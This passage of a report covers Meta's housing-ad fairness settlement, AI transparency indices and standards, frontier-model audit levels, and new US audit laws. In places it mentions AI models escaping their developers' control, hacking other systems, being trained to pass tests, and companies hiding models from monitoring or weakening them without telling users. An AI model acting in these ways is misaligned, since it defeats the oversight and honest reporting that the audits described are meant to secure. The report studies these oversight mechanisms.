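| Share of advertisements with | First target, April 2023 | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
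| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met every target for advertisements with at least 300 impressions, though in late 2023 it beat one by only 1.2 percentage points. Some of the improvement in 2024 may come from a rule change. The 2023 figures excluded advertisements that began before the four-month period, while the 2024 figures included those that ended during it.

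Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from Meta's totals for each advertisement and got identical results. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that its totals were right. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process to check how the process sampled users and estimated race. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

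The review uncovered one fault. While examining the tests on invented data, Meta found that its software often sampled too few users when it measured the eligible audience. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that about one sample in ten in late 2023 contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. The fault was too small to affect compliance, and by mid-2024 over 99.9% of samples contained at least three-quarters of the users requested.

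### What independent tests found

Guidehouse's results do not show how many advertisements would have met the targets without the new system. Imana and colleagues addressed this by running the same advertisement twice, once with the system and once without. They used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch the system on. They avoided actual housing advertisements because Meta can reject one that is not labelled as housing. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, and its audience came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

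They ran 36 such pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex. In all 18 pairs for race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs for sex, variance was already below 5% without the system. If housing advertisements behave similarly, Meta could have met much of its target for sex without changing anything, so the results for race are better evidence of a real change.

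The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they instead used the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system. This is partly circular, since advertisements tend to be close to their own average. The result is still informative because audiences for products as different as golf and hair care all ended up within ten points of the same racial mix, when none had been that close without the system.

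With the system on, advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The hair product advertisement ran in six pairs of copies with equal budgets, one with the system and one without. In four of the pairs, the copy with the system reached fewer people in both groups. The researchers call this "levelling down", because the gap between the groups shrinks without the advertisement reaching more people in either one.

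Meta had also promised to use the system for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. The researchers tested this by changing the label on the hair product advertisement. Its audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. The test covered only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta did much less where it had no binding target.

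The loss of reach may have been avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. These campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not easily split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target people by sex or race, but Meta could do it for them.

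### Whether meeting the target removed the harm

The harm in this case is that people miss the chance of a home because of their race or sex, but variance measures something narrower. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex.

The system also checks sex and race separately, so it can miss people excluded by a combination of the two. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta shows an advertisement only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers. Half the viewers are women and half are Black, so both variances are zero, although no Black men or white women see the advertisement. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticises this gap and the lack of protection for other groups, such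 as disabled people. Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) said the method would also cover age, but the settlement set no target for it.

The targets give an advertisement with a million impressions the same weight as one with just over a thousand. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions as skewed as before, though nobody has shown that it did. Advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions met the variance limits more often than the wider group with at least 300, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence about the very largest.

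Levelling down is harder to judge. A system that reached 10% fewer people overall might still be worthwhile if it showed more homes to people who had been missing out. In the hair product tests, the underserved groups were white people and men, and they mostly did not benefit. It is unknown whether Black users saw more advertisements for homes that Meta had mainly shown to white users, or whether anyone found a home as a result. The settlement probably reduced one cause of unequal access, but the published figures cannot show by how much.

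A better target would be based on the number of people reached in each combination of sex and race, with separate requirements for large and small advertisements and a ban on reducing total reach. Meta already has most of the data needed for this.

### Why Meta changed its system

The settlement required Meta to change the software itself, and the reviewer then checked whether the change had worked. New York's bias audits, by contrast, have no pass mark. Meta also had a deadline, and a judge could intervene if the company did not comply.

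An earlier settlement shows why it matters how success is measured. In 2019 Meta agreed with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a housing charity, to modify a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta made the promised change, but the settlement did not tie it to a measured result, and outside researchers later found that the modified tool still produced biased audiences, according to Imana and colleagues. The 2022 settlement ended the tool's use for housing advertisements.

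Numerical targets were possible because Meta could measure the skew for every advertisement and adjust it automatically. A court would find it much harder to set such a target for a recommender system's effect on elections. The case was also slow, taking more than four years from the original complaint in August 2018 to the launch of the new system.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows neither an early end nor an extension. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department is known to have said what happened on that date or whether Meta still uses the system. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists no reviewer's report for any period after August 2024, but it was last updated in January 2025.

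The limits on targeting are better documented. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still barred housing advertisers in the United States from choosing an audience by sex or ZIP code. Those limits date from the 2019 settlement and do not affect how Meta delivers an advertisement within the chosen audience. Researchers could find out whether the Variance Reduction System is still running by repeating the paired tests. The 72 advertisements would cost at most $1,440.

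## Standards for what AI developers and evaluators publish

The outside reviewer's reports on Meta's housing advertisements covered one system at one company, and were written because a settlement required them. Several schemes list what any AI developer or evaluator should publish, with the aim of making disclosure routine. Developers and evaluators can meet them by publishing the information, whatever the results show. There is some evidence that these schemes change what companies publish, but none yet that they change how AI systems behave.

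### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, published in December 2025. Its indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power (34 indicators), the model and its release (30), and how people use it (36).

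Companies get no partial credit. To earn the point for the size of its training data, a company must give a figure for each type of data, such as 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A statement that it used "large datasets" would earn nothing. For some indicators, a company can also earn the point by explaining why it cannot answer, for example because a contract forbids it or because only its cloud provider knows how much energy it used.

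Companies that take part get a form with example answers and have four weeks to complete it. Two researchers then independently score each answer. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company can object to its draft scores or disclose more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. If an important company declines to take part, the researchers write its report from public sources. These companies score about half as much as participants on average, partly because some information, such as an organisation chart, is rarely public.

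The researchers judge whether an answer is complete, but they have no inside access, so they cannot check whether it is true. The index is therefore an independent check on disclosure, not on the models.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

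### How OpenAI won one point and missed another

In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, OpenAI answered two indicators about external risk testing with the same text. It said it had given early access to outside assessors, including the US and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

The indicator "external risk evaluation" covers how many parties the developer contracted to evaluate risks. OpenAI received this point because it had identified two. "Pre-deployment risk evaluation" covers who tested the model before release, on what terms, and whether anyone was paid. OpenAI did not receive this point because it had disclosed neither the terms nor any payments. Readers could learn that the British institute had tested o3, but not whether OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing the results.

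The first point looks generous, because the indicator covers all contracted parties and OpenAI had not said that its list was complete. For that reason, the researchers refused the same text a point on a third indicator, about special access to the model. A difference of two or three points between companies may therefore reflect how the researchers scored them more than what the companies disclosed.

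### Why the average rose and then fell

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Indicators | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Nine unchanged, the rest revised or new | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

Most of the rise in 2024 reflects new disclosure. The indicators stayed the same, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them, largely because the researchers had begun asking them for reports. Some of this information was minor, such as a statement that a company had not used human labour to create its training data.

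The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because roughly 11 of the 17 points come from a change in which companies were included. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

The other six points may not all come from companies disclosing less, either. The researchers made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for an incomplete description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained for late in development. They made others easier, for instance by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on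 the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria, but readers who see only the title will miss it.

Some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta gave the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many. It also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and almost all its answers followed the format of the researchers' examples.

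Scores may rise in the next edition largely because of the EU AI Act rather than the index itself. The Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers aligned their indicators with the official template for that summary.

### IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 12792

The index compares companies, whereas IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of a single product, such as a robot or a medical diagnosis system. Different people need different information, so the standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

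For users, the levels run roughly as follows.

- Level 0: the product offers no transparency.
- Level 1: the user gets written information, including examples of how the product will behave.
- Level 2: the user can learn the same things interactively, for example in a simulation.
- Level 3: the user can ask why the product has just done something and get a brief explanation.
- Level 4: the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation.
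- Level 5: the product explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user.

An assessor can test most of this directly. If a robot vacuum cleaner is meant to reach level 3, the assessor can wait until it turns away from a doorway and ask it why. The standard does not fix the level a product must reach, so a buyer or regulator can demand, for example, level 4 for users and level 2 for the public. Reaching level 5 does not show that a product works well or safely.

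ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, defines a vocabulary for information that people might disclose about an AI system. It covers the system's context of use, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets, and explains why different audiences might want each item. A hospital and a software company could use it to agree on what "information about the training data" means in a contract. It does not set a minimum level of disclosure. NIST is drafting a related standard for documenting datasets and models, which it plans to propose to standards bodies.

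There is little public evidence of how companies use either standard. People who worked on IEEE 7001 have published worked examples, but these concern fictional products. ISO/IEC 12792 is probably too new to have had much effect.

### STREAM and tests for chemical and biological risk

When the largest developers release a model, they usually publish a model report, or "system card", which describes their safety tests. Some of these tests assess whether the model could help people misuse chemistry or biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives 28 criteria for what a report should disclose about such tests. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test contained, which safeguards were active, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities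 and AI companies.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked by software, so the comparison uses 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were met fully. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, full details of how the testers had prompted the model, and a description of a result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

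Each report on its own did worse than this combined total. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For one test that all three companies had used, Google gave a margin of error but did not say how human experts had scored, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported how the experts had scored but gave no margin of error.

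Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' published scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and close to them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of a laboratory troubleshooting test, in which each question had one correct answer. It reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. On the version that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The creators published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it, but it could have warned that an easy version might hide a difference between the models.

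All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison does not show whether the standard has changed anything. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time. McCaslin helped write STREAM, so she has an interest in finding it useful.

More recent evidence suggests that reporting has not steadily improved. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Data is contaminated if it contains test questions, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic had also added a security measure that weakens the model on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Even so, the analysis rated Anthropic's contamination disclosures above those of OpenAI and Google.

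### Audit cards

STREAM mainly covers the test, but readers also need to know about the tester, for the same reason they might want to know who paid for a drug trial. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who evaluates an AI system should publish six kinds of information, along with their assumptions, the limits of their work and the reasons for their choices. They can publish this as a separate document or as part of an existing report.

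One study examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025 to find out how much evaluators already disclose. It scored each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

| What an audit card should disclose | Average score, out of 2 | Reports with any information, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 | 12 |
| What they evaluated, and for what purpose | 1.25 | 20 |
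| How they did it | 1.15 | 20 |
| Their access to the model, time and other resources | 0.35 | 7 |
| Who chose them and who paid them | 0.15 | 3 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 | 18 |

Many of the 20 reports come from developers who tested their own models and may not have thought to explain how they chose their staff. Seven come from outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but none of these explains how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and only three give any information about access. This information matters because an evaluator with two days and limited access could easily miss a problem that another would find in a month.

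Governments have also begun to advise evaluators on what to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), tells evaluators to explain a test's purpose and document its methods, data and measures. It is part of a series with contributions from the EU, France and Singapore.

### Can a transparent developer still be unsafe?

A developer could meet all of these disclosure standards and still release a dangerous model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index even gives points for admitting some weaknesses. A developer can earn eight points by stating that it had no outside evaluators, did nothing after training to reduce the model's risks, took no measures against theft of the model, and had no threshold at which it would delay a release. OpenAI had all four safeguards to some extent but earned only six of the eight points because its disclosures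 were incomplete. Similarly, an evaluator gets full marks for the audit card item on review by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and justifying this.

These rules make sense for measuring candour, but they mean that nobody should read the scores as safety ratings. A low score is also poor evidence of bad conduct. *Silent Updates* (2026), which rates what developers disclose about their models after release, warns that a low score on its scale is "not evidence of misconduct or deceptive intent".

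Developers also make a version of this objection. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic declined to name the sources of its licensed data, partly because naming them "does not necessarily make the development more responsible".

The usual reply is that disclosure makes other checks possible. A developer that admits it has no risk thresholds gives regulators, customers and journalists something specific to challenge. Researchers could work out how far missing data might change New York's bias figures only because employers had published those figures. This reply is convincing for information that lets somebody test a claim or act on it, such as the version of a test or the terms of an evaluator's contract, but weaker for an organisation chart, which earns the same single point.

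The reply also holds only if somebody uses the information, and the index cannot show whether anyone does. One of the index's clearest successes concerns disclosure of protections against theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the US government found that 11 had published nothing about their measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described theirs, some because the researchers had asked. However, the two groups of companies differ, and those that answered may have had the measures in place for years.

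### Reasons to withhold some details

Some details should stay private. A safety test can lose its value if a developer publishes all the questions, just as face recognition test sets lose theirs once published. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Google told the index's researchers that details about its training data could help people plant harmful material in it. It also said that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods.

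Companies also have self-interested reasons for withholding information. Several are facing copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to name the sources of their training data. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. IBM, by contrast, earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. This suggests that secrecy on these subjects is partly a choice, although IBM may have less to lose because its models are further from the frontier.

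Whether secrecy is justified depends on what is being withheld. A developer can usually publish one sample question, with sensitive parts removed, without spoiling the test. Attackers seem unlikely to benefit from knowing whether an evaluator was paid.

Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting details that really are sensitive. STREAM goes further and gives developers credit for details they withhold if a third party confirms that those details exist and are adequate. Readers then have to trust the third party, so they need to know who chose it, who paid it and what it was allowed to see. Evaluators disclosed less about these points than about anything else in the survey.

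## AI Assurance Levels and the laws that require frontier audits

Under disclosure standards, readers depend on what developers say about themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors check those statements using confidential company information, and set out four levels of confidence for the results. In July, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Six AI companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so it is too early to say whether they will change developers' behaviour.

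### Why audit the whole company

Auditors can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

- The auditor tests the wrong model. A developer has many versions of its models, including some that only its own staff use. A good result for the public version is little evidence about the others.
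- The settings change. After the audit, the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, and the same model becomes easier to misuse.
- Safe parts make an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it take many steps in a row.
- The security is in the wrong place. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, less carefully. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

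To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and its governance. Examining the hardware could reveal a large unannounced model, since it would still need chips to run on. Governance includes who approves a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff feel free to cut corners.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. This list largely matches guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When Brundage and colleagues compared the list with leading developers' own safety policies, they found that the policies fully covered only theft. They also checked the list against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that it covered every incident involving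 frontier AI that they judged serious. They chose to leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The proposal would also take several decisions away from developers. At present, developers usually give evaluators confidential access under private contracts, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own measures, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. They also could not watch the tests, since they might then train their models to pass them.

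Developers reasonably worry that audits could lead to leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, much as advisers do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

### The four levels

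| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Differences between written policy and practice, and any system the company does not mention | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and interviews across the company | Faults outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
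| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

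The costs are rough estimates. The levels describe how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for every company whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. Their main reason is that companies could start without waiting for new methods, since AAL-1 is the highest level current assessments reach and some evaluators have already done work at this level. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where the risks are greater. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, whereas an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

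They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but considered both dates uncertain.

The scheme's weak point is its lowest level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call an engagement at this level an audit. This leaves room for audit washing, since few readers will know that "AAL-1" can mean a few weeks spent on one system.

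### What an auditor could conclude about one claim

Suppose a developer claims that every model it runs, including those that only its staff use, has working safeguards against cyberattacks. In fact, two of its 40 internal models have none.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks testing the public model. The safeguards block every attack the auditor tries, and the company provides a written policy that applies the same safeguards to internal models. The auditor can report that the public model passed and that the policy exists, but the audit does not cover the two faulty models.

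At AAL-2, the auditor asks for a list of internal models, picks ten of the 40 at random and checks their logs. The chance that neither faulty model is among the ten is about 56% (30/40 × 29/39). In that case, the auditor would truthfully report that every model in the sample had safeguards. Checking more models would reduce this risk, unless the developer had left both faulty models off the list.

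At AAL-3, the auditor can check all 40 models and compare the list with the company's computing records. If 5% of the company's chips are doing work that matches no listed model, the auditor can ask what they are running. This would probably expose an unlisted model, as long as the records are genuine.

An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company's records may be false. Chips would have to produce evidence of what they had run, inspectors could arrive without notice, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. The audit's conclusion would hold even if the company had tried hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level of confidence to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

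An honest company with good records could get most of the benefit from AAL-2, because its list would be complete. The two highest levels mainly protect against dishonesty, so their value depends on how much outsiders distrust the developer.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, explains that Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

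The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies.

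From 2028, each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition is much narrower than the scope Brundage and colleagues propose, and it would normally exclude a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. But the framework must cover models the company uses internally, which many product laws would not cover.

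The auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties. The Act does not say how much non-compliance is acceptable, so auditors will have to decide.

A larger problem is that the developer sets many of the criteria it is audited against. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The auditor can check whether the company ran the simulations and whether it added the safeguards after a score of 55%. If the model scored 45% and the company did nothing, the Act gives the auditor no basis for saying that the threshold was too high. Certifiers face the same problem under ISO/IEC 42001, where the company's criteria are usually confidential. In Illinois the framework is public, so outsiders can at least criticise a lenient threshold, unless the company redacts it.

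The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

The Act requires the company to give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The Act does not specifically mention access to the models, so an auditor who wants to run tests would have to argue that the tests are necessary for judging compliance. A company could probably satisfy the Act with an audit based mostly on documents.

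The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the rules, recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the methods and the evidence. It must also list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Evaluators of AI models have tended to leave these details out of their reports.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act gives them no general right to the full one, so they may know little more than the public about the most sensitive findings.

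A bad report could have legal consequences. Because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, an auditor who finds that a company skipped a promised test has probably found a violation. Violations carry penalties, and Latham & Watkins lists a separate penalty for subsequent ones. Developers also break the law if they make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A favourable audit might help a developer argue that its statement was reasonable.

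### Laws about auditors in California and Virginia

California's two new laws regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The governor signed both in September 2026.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show that they have the expertise to assess AI risks and must propose the tests and methods they would use. Verification organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

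The second law creates a public register by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the public will be able to report misconduct, and that the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration requires less than designation under SB 813, and it does not show that the state has tested the auditor's technical skill.

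Legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on auditor independence before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues had recommended a cooling-off period to prevent this.

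Virginia's HB 797 goes less far. It directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a law. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, legislators should be considering a bill in early 2027. The coalition advocates for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California.

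### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

- Controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
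- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

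The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

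Audit criteria should exist before the audit starts, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The auditors may help write the standards they later apply, or the companies may write them knowing who will audit them.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor almost entirely to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the consultants who designed its controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 certification would not allow. The company could also limit the audit to one model, and the published commitments do not require it to release the report.

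Signing the accord will probably not exempt a company from the Illinois audits. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if the federal version has equivalent requirements for incident reporting and independent audits. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not meet that standard.

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
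|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Nobody | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Key dates | Audits start in January 2028 | Auditor criteria due by January 2028, register by January 2029 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | The state | Nobody |
| Who sets the criteria | The Act, and the developer in its framework | Auditors propose methods to the state | The companies |
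| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for auditors, and the register | No stated duty to publish |
| Consequence of a bad result | Possible penalties for the developer | None for the developer under these laws | None in law |

### Are there standards to audit against?

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for gathering evidence and staying independent, but nobody has an equivalent for showing that a model cannot help to build a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

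The California Chamber of Commerce used this argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative Laura Bennett called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". Many of the chamber's members might have to pay for audits, but the concern is fair because customers may assume that the state vouches for the auditors on its register.

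The objection is weaker against the Illinois audits, because much of the work is factual. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether anyone read the results before the release, without a new science of AI safety. The lack of standards matters more when the auditor has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Illinois could ask auditors to report on these two questions separately, so that readers don't give a tentative judgment about safety more weight because it appears beside a definite finding about missing tests.

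Waiting for complete standards could also delay them, since auditors and developers will probably learn what a good standard should contain by trying to carry out audits. But early audits help with this only if auditors publish enough about their methods for others to find the faults.

### Who should write the standards and approve the auditors?

Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. They know their systems best, but they would be deciding the criteria for their own assessment.

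According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write minimum standards for compliance with the law and more advanced ones based on best practice. Under the final law, the agency consults working groups about standards and sets criteria for auditors. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may correct one another's errors, but they share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet.

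Manheim and colleagues have argued that independent boards should write audit standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new board would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. They also want auditors to be accredited at different levels and for particular specialities, such as biosecurity.

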